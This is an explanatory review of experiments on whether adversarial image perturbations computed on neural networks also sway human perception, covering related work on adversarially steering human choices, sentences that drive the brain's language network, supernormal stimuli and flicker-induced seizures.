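Elsayed and colleagues tested perturbed photographs on 38 people, who had to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random high-contrast patterns to limit further processing. At this speed people make mistakes even on unperturbed pictures, so a weak influence can change the error rate. The brain also has less time to use feedback from later visual areas, and the networks in the experiment had no such feedback.

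The researchers computed each perturbation against ten networks at once to make it more likely to transfer. They gave each network a first layer that imitates the retina by blurring the picture more towards its edges. Without this layer, an attack might rely on fine detail that people can't see out of the corner of their eye. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32/255. This change is visible, but people with unlimited time still generally named the right object.

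A visible perturbation could cause errors by making the picture harder to see. To control for this, the researchers also showed each picture with its perturbation turned upside down. The flipped perturbation has the same size and almost the same statistics, but no longer lines up with the picture. The researchers tested both versions on two networks that they hadn't used to compute the attack. The flipped perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of answers, while the attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

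People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues, who report the same experiment, put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. The difference was fairly consistent. If we count each person once for every pair of classes they saw, accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in 61 of 91 cases.

Even with the flipped control, the upright perturbation could cause more errors without making the dog look like a cat, for example by covering the dog's face while the flipped one covers the grass. Elsayed and colleagues also ran a condition that largely avoids this problem. They showed, for instance, an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and asked whether it was a cat or a dog. Neither answer was right, and there was no cat or dog for the perturbation to hide. People chose the targeted class more often than chance for all three pairs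 of classes. The perturbations in this condition were slightly larger, at 40/255.

The perturbations may still cause some of the extra errors by covering parts of the picture. In a later version with no time limit, 50 people choosing between cat and dog were wrong on 13.5% of pictures with upright perturbations and 8.9% of those with flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that covering could also explain some of the original effect.

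It is unclear why more time helps. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback within the visual system may correct the errors, which would make people with enough time truly more robust. But people might be just as vulnerable to other perturbations that nobody can find by attacking networks without feedback.

### Which picture looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbations, capped at 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255. Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side until they chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat or a bottle. Both versions showed the same object, so the object couldn't determine the choice.

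The researchers attacked six networks at once. They rotated, resized and shifted the picture at random during the search so that the result would work on different screens and at different viewing distances. Each participant completed 96 real trials and eight with an obvious answer, such as a choice between unaltered pictures of a dog and a cat. The researchers excluded people who failed these checks, which left nearly 400 in each of three experiments.

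| Original photograph | The two versions | Choices above 50% | Explanation this rules out | Explanation this leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat (389 people) | One more cat-like to networks, one less | 3 to 5 points | An answer to a meaningless question | One version is just sharper |
| Something else (396 people) | One perturbed towards "cat", one with the same perturbation mirrored | 5 to 7 points | A difference in the size or statistics of the perturbations | People choose the version that looks more distorted |
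| Something else (389 people) | One perturbed towards "cat", one towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points | A general preference for one version | People interpret an odd question in different ways |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average over all four perturbation sizes. The cat is an example of the several classes tested, and the bias was reliable for every class or pair of classes in each experiment. The bias grew with perturbation size, and the effects disappeared when the researchers shuffled the data.

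The experiment with two targets is the most convincing. In some blocks of trials, people chose which version looked more like a cat, and in others, which looked more like a truck. Suppose the version perturbed towards "cat" is simply sharper, and people choose it 70% of the time whatever the question. They will then match the networks on 70% of the cat questions and 30% of the truck questions, or 50% overall. People can score above 50% only if their choices change with the question in the way the networks predict.

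The experiment with mirrored perturbations needed a further check because people found the unmirrored versions more distorted. A separate test showed that they weren't basing their choices on this difference.

With changes of at most 2/255, participants in the two-target experiment agreed with the networks on 52% of trials. This figure comes from about 9,300 choices if each person's trials were divided equally among the four sizes of change. Random guessing in a sample that large would vary by only about half a percentage point around 50%, so the result is very unlikely to be luck. For one person with 24 such trials, guessing would vary by about 10 points, which would make the bias impossible to detect.

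### Why a comparison reveals what naming hides

A simple model shows how a perturbation can affect comparisons without changing what people call an object. Suppose the visual system computes a score for each class, and each score fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1. A photograph of an omelette scores 6 on average for "omelette" and 0 for "cat", and a perturbation raises the average cat score by 0.07.

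If people have to name the object, they say "cat" only when the cat score happens to exceed the omelette score. The perturbation raises the chance of this from about 11 in a million to 14 in a million, a change too small for any experiment of this kind to detect. If they compare the perturbed picture with an unperturbed copy, the omelette score doesn't matter. They choose the picture with the higher cat score, which is the perturbed one 52% of the time.

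The comparison therefore measures whether the perturbation moves people's perception towards "cat" at all, not whether it does so enough to change what they see. In this model, the perturbation moves perception about a hundredth of the way from "omelette" to "cat". Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made relatively few errors when classifying single pictures, even with a perturbation of 16/255.

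Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. Neither picture looked anything like a cat, and neither answer contradicted what was in the photograph, so it would be misleading to say that the participants were fooled.

An average of 52% could also come from a strong effect on a few trials. For example, people would average 52% if the perturbation determined their choice on 4% of trials and they guessed on the rest. But in the experiment with two targets, the researchers found no sign that a few unusual pictures were responsible.

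Networks respond much more strongly than people. On the same kind of two-way choice at 2/255, a network not used to compute the perturbations gave the predicted answer 85.3% of the time. This is a fairer comparison than most because both the people and the network faced a transfer attack. But the network was probably more similar to the six attacked networks than people are, and some participants must have answered without paying attention, which pulls the human average towards 50%.

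Even a weak bias could matter if millions of people saw the same altered picture. Veerabadran and colleagues raise this concern, but they tested only animals and objects, so they don't know whether a perturbation could, for example, make a politician look more trustworthy.

### Which networks produce stronger effects?

Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the imitation retina was important, because a picture they made without it looked to them less like the target. Veerabadran and colleagues later found no reliably strong benefit from it, so the attack on people doesn't depend on copying this part of the eye.

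They also compared two types of network. Convolutional networks combine information from neighbouring parts of a picture, as early visual cortex does. Self-attention networks can combine information from any parts, however far apart, and their design isn't based on the visual system. The researchers trained both types on the same data, and the two were almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures. In separate tests, perturbations from the two types produced agreement of 51.5% and 52.5%, a difference too small to be reliable.

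The result was clearer when nearly 400 people compared two versions of a photograph directly. Both versions were perturbed towards the same class, and people chose the one that looked more like that class. They picked the version from the self-attention networks 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance.

The self-attention networks' greater reliance on shape may explain this preference. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, they had a shape bias of 46.9%, compared with 41.7% for the convolutional networks. Their perturbations also contained more edges, and people tended to choose the version with more edges.

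The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. The two types of network differ in many ways besides their use of shape, and the correlation between edges and people's choices was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. The experiment also lacked the reversed question that made the two-target experiment convincing. Both perturbations targeted the same class, so people might have preferred whichever one had more visible structure. The researchers ruled out differences in brightness and contrast, but edges can stand out without changing either.

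Other work also suggests that the features a network uses matter more than its accuracy. *Adversarial Alignment* (2023) found that as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, attacks on them were less likely to target the features people use to recognise objects. Training networks to rely on the same features as people reversed this trend. Attacks on robust networks may affect people even more. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that attacks on one such network change about 10% of small photographs enough that people no longer think the original label fits.

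### Degraded pictures, guesses or shared features?

Damage to the picture can't explain the main results. It could make people less accurate, but it wouldn't lead them to choose "dog" for one aeroplane and "cat" for another, or make their preference between two versions depend on the question they were asked.

Educated guessing is harder to exclude. Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to use their own judgement, but also told them that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's. At 16/255, some participants may have noticed a faint outline and worked out which answer it suggested. This is less plausible at 2/255, where the two pictures look virtually identical. Guessing also fits poorly with the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which neither answer was right. Deliberate reasoning should take time, but the bias was reliable among people's faster responses and not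 among their slowest.

A guess can also be evidence that people and networks use the same features. If a perturbation contains a faint trace of a cat's ear, both a network and a person can use it, even if the person does so unknowingly. The fooling images are weaker evidence because a colour may match dozens of labels, and the result depends largely on which alternatives the researchers offer. In the two-target experiment, people chose between different perturbations of the same photograph, and their choices went in the predicted direction.

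Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. They argue that people and networks don't agree mainly because of a similar design, since self-attention networks predict people's choices at least as well as convolutional ones. Their conclusion is reasonable, but they reached it by elimination. No experiment changed the statistics of a network's training images and then tested whether its attacks still worked on people.

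*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence. A perturbation computed on one network usually looks like noise. When the researchers averaged perturbations computed for the same picture on 270 networks, recognisable shapes appeared, such as the outline of a shark. People shown the averaged perturbations without the photographs identified the class of the original picture 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The averaged perturbations also transferred well to four test networks, reducing their accuracy from 81.8% to 13.2%. Perturbations of the same size from a single network reduced it only to 63.3%.

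This result shows that perturbations can contain features people recognise, hidden under noise that differs from network to network. It doesn't show exactly what swayed the participants in the other experiments, because these attacks were untargeted. Most of the shapes were inverted traces of the object already in the picture, whereas an attack towards "cat" has to add something new.

This makes it hard to use the experiments on people to test for superposition. Attacking many networks at once tends to cancel the parts of a perturbation that exploit how one network packs its features. The parts that remain are more likely to be real traces of an object, which could sway a person slightly even if features in the brain didn't interfere with each other.

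## Can small image changes make people see something else?

Perturbations computed on standard networks shift people's choices by a few percentage points. Gaziv and colleagues got far larger effects by attacking robust networks. Their perturbations made people name a different animal from the one originally photographed on about 90% of trials. The changes were small compared with the distance between two ordinary photographs. If nearly everyone sees a frog in the altered image, they may be mistaken, or the changes may have made it a picture of a frog.

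### Nine kinds of animal

The researchers had reasons to expect robust networks to work. Attacks on these networks often produce changes that look meaningful to people, and Guo and colleagues had found that the networks' units are about as sensitive as neurons in monkey IT cortex. Robust networks still make mistakes when perturbations are large enough, and if the networks closely resemble human vision, people should make some of the same mistakes.

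Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people online and showed them one picture at a time for 200 milliseconds, in the centre of the screen and with no mask afterwards. Participants chose the best description from dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect, with no time limit. The researchers used four versions of ResNet-50 to design the image changes, one standard and three robust ones trained against perturbations of size 1, 3 and 10.

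Some wrong answers come from inattention, so the researchers mixed in pictures of a blue circle or triangle. Each person's errors on these gave an estimate of γ, the share of trials on which that person answered at random. The corrected rate of choosing a label is

p = (observed rate − γ/9) / (1 − γ)

For someone who guesses on 5% of trials, an observed rate of 57.6% becomes 60%. The correction changed little because the average γ was 4.9% and the median was zero.

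Untargeted perturbations of size 30, computed on the network trained at size 3, led people away from the original category about 90% of the time. Perturbations computed on the standard network had almost no effect. The supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* reports that people erred on 11.6% of unaltered photographs, and that random noise within the same limit raised this only to 13.4%.

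In a harder test, the researchers tried to make people see a specific category. For each photograph, they made eight perturbations, one towards each of the other categories. At size 30, people chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations made with the standard network had the same size limit and again had no effect, so size can't explain why these attacks worked so much better than earlier ones.

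A perturbation of size 30, if spread evenly, changes each pixel value by about 20/255. The change is probably easy to see when the picture is next to the original, but participants judged each picture alone.

People were still harder to fool than the networks, and changing the same share of their answers took a perturbation about twice as large as for a robust network. The comparison is fair because both faced transfer attacks. Stronger adversarial training didn't always make a network's perturbations more effective on people. Those from the network trained at size 10 disrupted people's answers less than those from the network trained at size 3.

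In tests with perturbations of size 20, increasing the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. In the earlier experiment with brief glimpses, by contrast, people generally named the right object when they had unlimited time.

### Blends and unfamiliar pictures

Gaziv and colleagues tested whether any change towards a picture of a frog would make people more likely to answer "frog". They blended each photograph with a randomly chosen one from the target category, within the same size limit. Blends up to size 30 had no effect on people's choices. A blend of that size covers only about 23% of the distance between two typical photographs, so the original animal still dominates.

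They also tried other starting pictures, again with perturbations of size 30.

| Starting picture | Choices of the intended category |
|---|---|
| Photographs from the main experiment | 60% |
| Photographs of the same animals from other sources | 51% |
| Arbitrary everyday photographs | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

So the effect doesn't depend on the particular collection of photographs. The 70% for noise is less impressive than it looks, because noise contains no animal to compete with the target and people had to choose one of the nine labels. Everyday photographs that show none of the nine animals have the same problem. The researchers also note that perturbed noise often didn't look convincingly like some of the targets.

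The method also worked for new targets such as koalas and zebras, though less well on average. For these, the researchers moved the network's activity towards its average over 60 example pictures.

An average of 60% could mean that 60% of the pictures convince everyone and the rest convince no one, or that every picture convinces 60% of people. Some pictures had answers from only two people, too few to tell which is true. Gaziv and colleagues leave open which changes work on everyone and whether such a small change exists for every photograph. They treat their rates as lower bounds, as Guo and colleagues did with their measurements on neurons.

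### Has the picture become a frog?

Kumar (2018), in *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, gives an example in which changing one pixel turns a 6 into a 5. As Kumar says, this dramatically changes what people perceive, but a person who answers "5" is correct because the picture now shows a 5.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, make the same point with photographs. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in a change with an L2 norm of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry in a change with a norm of 22. Random changes of the same size were imperceptible. Small objects cover few pixels, so replacing one can be a small change by this measure.

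Gaziv and colleagues stress that their perturbations are far smaller than the typical distance of 130 between natural images. However, the L2 norm adds up squared changes, and (30/130)² is about 5%. A perturbation of size 30 could therefore replace about 5% of a photograph with part of another one. This is a square of roughly 52 by 52 pixels, which is large enough to contain a small frog.

The perturbations probably do more than paste in a small animal. If a dog fills much of the original picture, it would still be plainly visible after a tiny frog was pasted in the corner. When the researchers targeted two animals at once, the features of both seemed to merge rather than sit side by side. But the blending control doesn't rule out pasting, because a blend spreads its change over the whole picture. A cut-out of the target animal would be a better comparison.

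Reversing the method is another way to find out what the perturbations contain. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) perturbed pictures to raise a robust network's score for the correct category. In a task with 16 kinds of animal, people recognised the altered pictures more accurately, and larger perturbations helped more. Ordinary enhancement methods, such as adjusting contrast, did not help even though they changed the pictures more.

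Talbot and colleagues then used the method to teach people to recognise moth species, skin lesions and abnormal tissue. Learners saw enhanced pictures at first, and the enhancement faded during training. On unaltered test pictures, their accuracy was above chance by a margin 33% to 72% larger than that of people with ordinary training. For one moth species, the enhancement had enlarged the distinctive wing spots.

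This suggests that the perturbations strengthen features found in real members of a category. The evidence is not conclusive, because the learners also saw easier pictures first, which could explain part of the gain. Strengthening something already in a picture, such as the spots on a moth, is also easier than adding a frog to a picture of a dog. Still, the result makes perturbations from robust networks look more like changes to what a picture shows than like the noise that fools a standard network.

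### The crocodile conjecture

A stricter size limit would make it harder to argue that the picture itself had changed. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, proposed one a few months before Gaziv and colleagues published their results. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no tiny perturbation can make people see a photograph of bananas as a crocodile. To prove them wrong, an experiment would have to meet these conditions:

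- No pixel value changes by more than 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The viewer looks straight at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds.
- The viewer has to choose between "banana" and "crocodile".

Wichmann and Geirhos require attacks that work for any picture and any target, so bananas and crocodiles are only an example. They therefore exclude pictures that are hard or ambiguous, as well as visual illusions, which depend on particular arrangements. They also discount the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, because people made many mistakes even on unaltered pictures and chose only between related categories.

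Gaziv and colleagues came close to meeting the conditions on viewing, starting pictures and targets, but not the one on size. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a limit of 0.01 per value allows an L2 norm of at most 3.9, and their main results used perturbations with norms nearly eight times that. Their experiment therefore does not refute the crocodile conjecture.

But the conjecture implies less about human vision than it seems to. Wichmann and Geirhos illustrate the limit of 0.01 with a standard ResNet-50, which fails at that size. Adversarial training at size 3 aims to make a network withstand changes nearly that large, and almost any classifier would pass if the limit were low enough. A more informative measure is how large a perturbation is needed to change answers, and by that measure people and a robust network seem to differ by a factor of about two.

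Tramèr and colleagues explain why any fixed limit on pixel changes will be too loose for some pictures or too strict for others. An ideal measure of distance would always place two pictures of the same thing closer together than pictures of different things. They proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label a picture by finding the nearest labelled one.

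### Who decides what a picture shows?

Research on networks usually treats people's answers as the correct ones. If we apply the same rule to people, they can never be wrong as a group, because whatever most of them see is correct by definition.

Elsayed and colleagues recognised this problem. They contrast object recognition with deciding whether a number is prime, where the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The right answer for a perturbed photograph is harder to define, because the image probably no longer corresponds to any real scene. They used the label people had given the original photograph and assumed that a small perturbation doesn't change the true category. This is reasonable for changes of 2/255, but at size 30, whether the true category has changed is the question in dispute.

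Whether a network counts as robust can depend on whether the correct label is the original one or the one people give the altered image. Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits so that people would read them as different digits, changing each pixel value by up to 0.4. They then tested a network mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate under any change of that size. On 100 digits altered by an algorithm, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with what people now saw only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The network is robust by the original labels, which would mean that many of the people were fooled, but it is often wrong by the people's labels because it ignores changes that alter what they see.

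Some photographs no longer fit their original labels after an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite such pictures in one place as a sign of "brittleness in human visual perception", and elsewhere call them invalid test images that count unfairly against networks.

Several standards would avoid the circularity, though each has a cost.

When there is a physical scene, it can settle whether people are seeing correctly. If somebody paints a pattern on a live turtle and everyone takes it for a crab, everyone is wrong. An altered digital picture has no such scene behind it. We could judge by the scene in the original photograph, but then a person who sees a pineapple pasted over a goldfinch would be wrong for not seeing the goldfinch.

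Another option is to compare a viewer's first answer with the same viewer's answer after a longer look. Elsayed and colleagues partly relied on this when they chose the size of their perturbations. The comparison works well for hasty mistakes, but it can't detect ones that persist.

The third option is agreement with other viewers. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, made in any way. An attack would succeed only if every human judge agreed on what the picture showed and the network confidently gave the other answer. *SCOOTER* (2025) also relies on labels from human annotators, and leaves out pictures that could correctly have several labels. If we apply this standard to people, we can show that one viewer is wrong, but we can't show that all viewers are wrong.

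The standards lead to different verdicts on a viewer who gives the new answer:

| Standard | Pineapple pasted over a goldfinch | Brief glimpse of a perturbed cat | Perturbation of size 30 from a robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene in the original photograph | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| Same viewer, longer look | No mistake | Mistake | Probably no mistake |
| Agreement with other viewers | No mistake | Mistake | No mistake if most viewers agree |

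By the second and third standards, the small effect in the glimpse experiment is a clearer case of human error than the large effect that Gaziv and colleagues found, because there is less reason to call people wrong when a perturbation convinces more of them and they stay convinced for longer.

Whichever of these standards is used, random changes of size 30 hardly affect what people report, while deliberately chosen changes of the same size usually alter it. Human category boundaries therefore lie much closer to ordinary photographs than tests with random noise suggest. Whether this is a weakness depends on whether the boundaries are in sensible places. Standard networks have boundaries that people find senseless, but the boundaries found in human vision using robust networks may just separate pictures that look like dogs from pictures that look like frogs.

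### Pictures that divide viewers

People disagree about pictures close to a boundary, so agreement can't serve as a standard there. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made such pictures using a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. They steered it towards digits that left one network undecided or made two networks disagree (for example, one might read a 3 and the other a 7).

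After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 pictures, or about six answers per picture. People disagreed about more than half of the pictures. For roughly 80% of them, at least four fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits, so the steering worked on both people and networks.

People and networks may still have different boundaries. One network's uncertainty about a picture correlated only weakly (0.08) with how much people disagreed about it. All the pictures came from near some network's boundary, which may have left too little variation for a strong correlation. After the researchers trained the network on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74.

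Some of the disagreement could be guesswork, since a person might read the same ambiguous digit differently on a second look. To test for stable differences between people, Wei and colleagues fitted a separate network to each of 18 people in a laboratory. They then generated new digits for pairs of participants, intended to look like, say, a 3 to one person and a 7 to the other.

The two people split between the intended digits about 3 percentage points more often than with the earlier pictures. When they split, each saw the digit intended for them about 12 points more often. The second increase is better evidence of personal differences, because a picture that was only more ambiguous would make people disagree more often without determining who saw which digit.

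These pictures are already ambiguous, so Wichmann and Geirhos would not count them as adversarial. But if boundaries differ from person to person, a small change to a clear photograph might move it across one person's boundary but not other people's. That person would then be wrong, judged by what other people agree they see. Researchers could search for such a change using a network fitted to that person's answers.

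## Do minds have such weaknesses outside object recognition?

Researchers can fit a network to people's decisions as well as to their vision, then use it to search for inputs that mislead people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used this method to steer people's choices in three simple games. Other possible weaknesses involve sentences that excite the brain's language areas, dummy beaks that gull chicks prefer to real ones, and flashing lights that cause seizures.

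Adversarial perturbations are small, cause wrong responses and are found by a search. Researchers disagree about what counts as a wrong response even in vision, so the fairest standard is whether the response defeats the subject's own goal. The experiments on choice come closest to meeting all three conditions, but interference between features doesn't seem to explain their results.

### Training an adversary on a model of people

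Dezfouli and colleagues worked in three steps:

1. They trained a recurrent network, which has an internal state that carries over from one trial to the next, to predict the choices of people playing an ordinary version of the game.
2. They froze this model and trained a second network, the adversary, against it. The adversary controlled the rewards or the order of the trials, and training reinforced whatever made the model behave as the researchers wanted.
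3. They tested the adversary on new people. In two of the games, the model followed each person's choices, and the adversary used the model's internal state to choose its next move.

This is a transfer attack, because the adversary learned only from the model. Training it directly on people would have taken far too many games.

In the first game, people chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent whenever their choice paid out. The adversary had to make them prefer one square, the target, while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each. The researchers fitted the model to data from 484 earlier players and tested the adversary on 157 new ones. The new players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if equal rewards led to equal preferences. The model chose it 76.4% of the time.

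Simulated games show how the adversary did this. It rewarded the target repeatedly at first, then only occasionally once the player had settled on it. It assigned rewards to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, so most of them went unnoticed.

Although the totals are fixed, the attack is more like choosing an unusual photograph than slightly altering an ordinary one. An adversarial schedule and a random one typically place about three quarters of their rewards on different trials, as do two random schedules.

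In the second game, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape, which appeared on 90% of 350 trials, and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and had no information about the player's responses. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order. The players knew the rule, so these were clearly errors by their own standard.

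The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people are more likely to press the key by mistake. It still spread them out, probably because a cluster would have made players more alert. The weakness may therefore be a lapse of attention or a growing habit of pressing the key.

The third game tested trust over ten rounds. In each round, the player received 20 units and could send some to a partner. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the partner chose how much to return. The adversary played the partner. The researchers trained one version to earn as much as possible and another to equalise the two players' total earnings.

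The selfish version earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The fair version left a smaller gap in earnings than either the random or the selfish partner. For example, if a player sent 10 units, returning a third of the tripled amount left both with 20. The method can therefore steer people towards outcomes that are good for them too.

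### Could a person have designed the attack?

The game with two squares comes from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). They wanted to compare mathematical models with psychological intuition as ways to influence choice. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an intuition-based entry that outperformed all the others.

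Their program rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, and interrupted the pattern if the player tried the other option. It mostly assigned the other option's rewards to trials on which the player seemed committed to the target, or left them until the end. The 262 players who faced it chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost the same as with the trained adversary. Even fixed schedules that the designers made by intuition reached about 64%, according to *Behind RaCaS*, an account of the project by one of the designers.

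Nobody compared the program and the trained adversary in the same experiment, but their similar results suggest that the search added little. It seems to have found a weakness that people could already exploit by intuition, whereas nobody could design an adversarial perturbation of a photograph that way.

Whether the players chose badly is also debatable. They wanted as many rewards as possible, and with the winning program they collected about 25, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who chose the two options about equally often averaged 28, compared with 24.6 for the others. But in the players' experience, the target did give a reward more often per choice, because the program hid the other option's rewards, so they drew a reasonable conclusion from misleading evidence.

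As in vision, an attack works badly if it relies on the wrong model. Dan and Loewenstein simulated a Q-learner, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of each option from past rewards and usually picks the one with the higher estimate. The Q-learner chose the target 70% of the time under an adaptive schedule optimised for it, but only 52% of the time under one optimised for a different model of choice.

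Dezfouli and colleagues found the same problem when they tested each adversary on the model the other was trained against. The adversary trained on the model of people made a simulated Q-learner choose the target 55.2% of the time, and the one trained on Q-learners made the model of people choose it 58.1% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues also warn that an adversary can push a model into situations absent from its training data, where its predictions may be poor. To limit this risk, they used recurrent networks with only 3 to 10 units.

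### Sentences that excite the language network

A search can also find inputs that strongly affect the brain without causing an error. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) searched for sentences that would produce strong or weak responses in the language network, a group of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes.

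Researchers scanned five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences, then fitted a weighted sum of the internal activity of the language model GPT2-XL to the average brain response. They used the weighted sum to predict responses to about 1.8 million sentences from existing texts, and selected the 250 sentences with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest.

| Experiment | Sentences chosen to excite | Sentences chosen to suppress |
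|---|---|---|
| Three new people, all types of sentence mixed | +85.7% | −97.5% |
| Four other people, sentences grouped by type | +12.9% | −56.6% |

The changes are relative to the average response to ordinary sentences, and they depend on the design of the experiment. In the mixed design, they are only 0.27 and 0.29 standard deviations of the response, which varies a lot from sentence to sentence, partly because of noise.

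Odd sentences such as "Turin loves me not, nor will" excited the language network, while plain ones such as "We were sitting on the couch" suppressed it. The network responded most strongly to sentences that were moderately grammatical and plausible. Tuckute and colleagues suggest that a sentence must resemble normal language to engage the network, and that among sentences that do, harder ones excite it more. These results differ from adversarial errors because working harder to process a strange sentence isn't a mistake, and the sentences were not small modifications of ordinary ones.

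The researchers also tried a method closer to an adversarial attack, using gradients to modify a random sentence. In two people, sentences modified to raise the response raised it by 57% relative to ordinary sentences, but those modified to lower it did not lower it. Many of the modified sentences were little more than lists of words. The researchers had not used such lists when fitting the model, so its predictions for them were probably unreliable.

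### Beaks that are better than real

Biologists have long known that animals may respond more strongly to an exaggerated dummy, called a supernormal stimulus, than to the real thing. For example, *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* describes classic experiments in which birds preferred to sit on a gigantic dummy egg, even though it was a cube and the wrong colour.

The best-known case involves gull chicks, which peck at a parent's bill to get food. In 1950 Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported that chicks peck more at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes near the end than at a parent's bill. They thought the rod resembled the bill as a newly hatched chick first sees it while crouching in the nest. *Pecking response in Lesser Black-backed Gull chicks Larus fuscus* found little support for this explanation, but some evidence that chicks prefer food with the same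 features as the rod.

Researchers have also questioned Tinbergen's account of a 1947 experiment on the red patch on the herring gull's beak. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated and extended the experiment. A companion history, whose abstract Machteld (2013) reproduces, reports sizeable discrepancies between the original study and Tinbergen's later descriptions of its methods and results. *Taking science on faith* (2009) quotes a news report that compares the study to an anecdote that grew more legendary with each retelling.

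These problems don't undermine the general idea, because other species also provide evidence for it. Quine and Cullen (1964), in *The pecking response of young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, report that tern chicks pecked more at a beak with a black tip, which adults have only in winter, than at a plain red one, the natural colour in the breeding season.

But exaggeration doesn't always work. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, researchers played the begging calls of cuckoo chicks to barn swallows and expected the parents to bring more food, but they didn't, and the males brought less.

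Extrapolation can explain the cases that do work. Suppose that a chick's rate of pecking depends on a weighted sum of redness, thinness and contrast. The weights only need to rank a parent's beak above other things in the nest. If every weight is 1, a beak that scores 1 on each feature totals 3, and a dummy rod with twice as much of each feature totals 6. Chicks rarely meet such an object in nature, so there has been little selection against the response. The chick wastes its pecks on a rod that provides no food, but the rod is very different from a beak, and experimenters designed it by hand. The explanation doesn't require interference, because it also works if every feature has its own neuron.

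### Flicker that triggers seizures

In 1997, an episode of the Japanese cartoon *Pokémon* showed red and blue light alternating at 12 Hz for a few seconds. *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* reports that 685 children had seizures. *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* reports that it was the first seizure for 76% of those affected.

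*International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* cites an estimate that 1 in 4,000 people have the condition. Their brains are unusually excitable, and a seizure starts only if light stimulates a critical population of neurons in visual cortex. The amount of cortex stimulated seems to matter. *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures* reviews a small 1979 study in which a small television was less likely to cause seizures than a large one at the same distance.

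A simple model shows how excitability can make activity unstable. Suppose each round of activity in a circuit triggers another round g times as large. If g is 0.9, activity falls to 12% of its original level after 20 rounds. If g is 1.1, it grows almost sevenfold. A seizure is this kind of runaway activity rather than a confusion between features.

The flicker was also a large, obvious change, and the programme's makers found it by accident. A broadcast can expose a rare weakness without any search because it shows the same stimulus to a huge number of people. Doctors make a limited search when they test for photosensitivity by flashing lights at different rates while recording brain activity. Broadcasting rules now restrict flashes that are faster than 3 Hz or cover more than a quarter of the screen. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* links these rules to a fall in television-related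 seizures in Japan.

### Is interference the cause?

| Case | Was the change small? | Did the response defeat the subject's own goal? | Did a search find the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | Totals fixed, timing free | Partly | Yes, but intuition did as well |
| Holding back for a rare shape | Totals fixed, order free | Yes | Yes |
| Trusting a partner | No | Sometimes, with the selfish partner | Yes |
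| Sentences for the language network | No | No | Yes |
| Dummy beaks | No | Yes, by wasting pecks | No |
| Flicker | No | Yes, by causing harm | No |

The game with rare shapes is the best match for an adversarial attack, although it produced only about two extra errors in 350 trials.

None of these studies measured how much the brain's codes for different features overlap. The Q-learner provides the best evidence that an adversary can steer choices without interference between features. It stores a separate value for each of the two options, so it doesn't have to pack features together. Yet the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained made it choose the target 73.4% of the time. Any learner that relies on the rewards it happens to find is vulnerable to this attack, however it represents those rewards.

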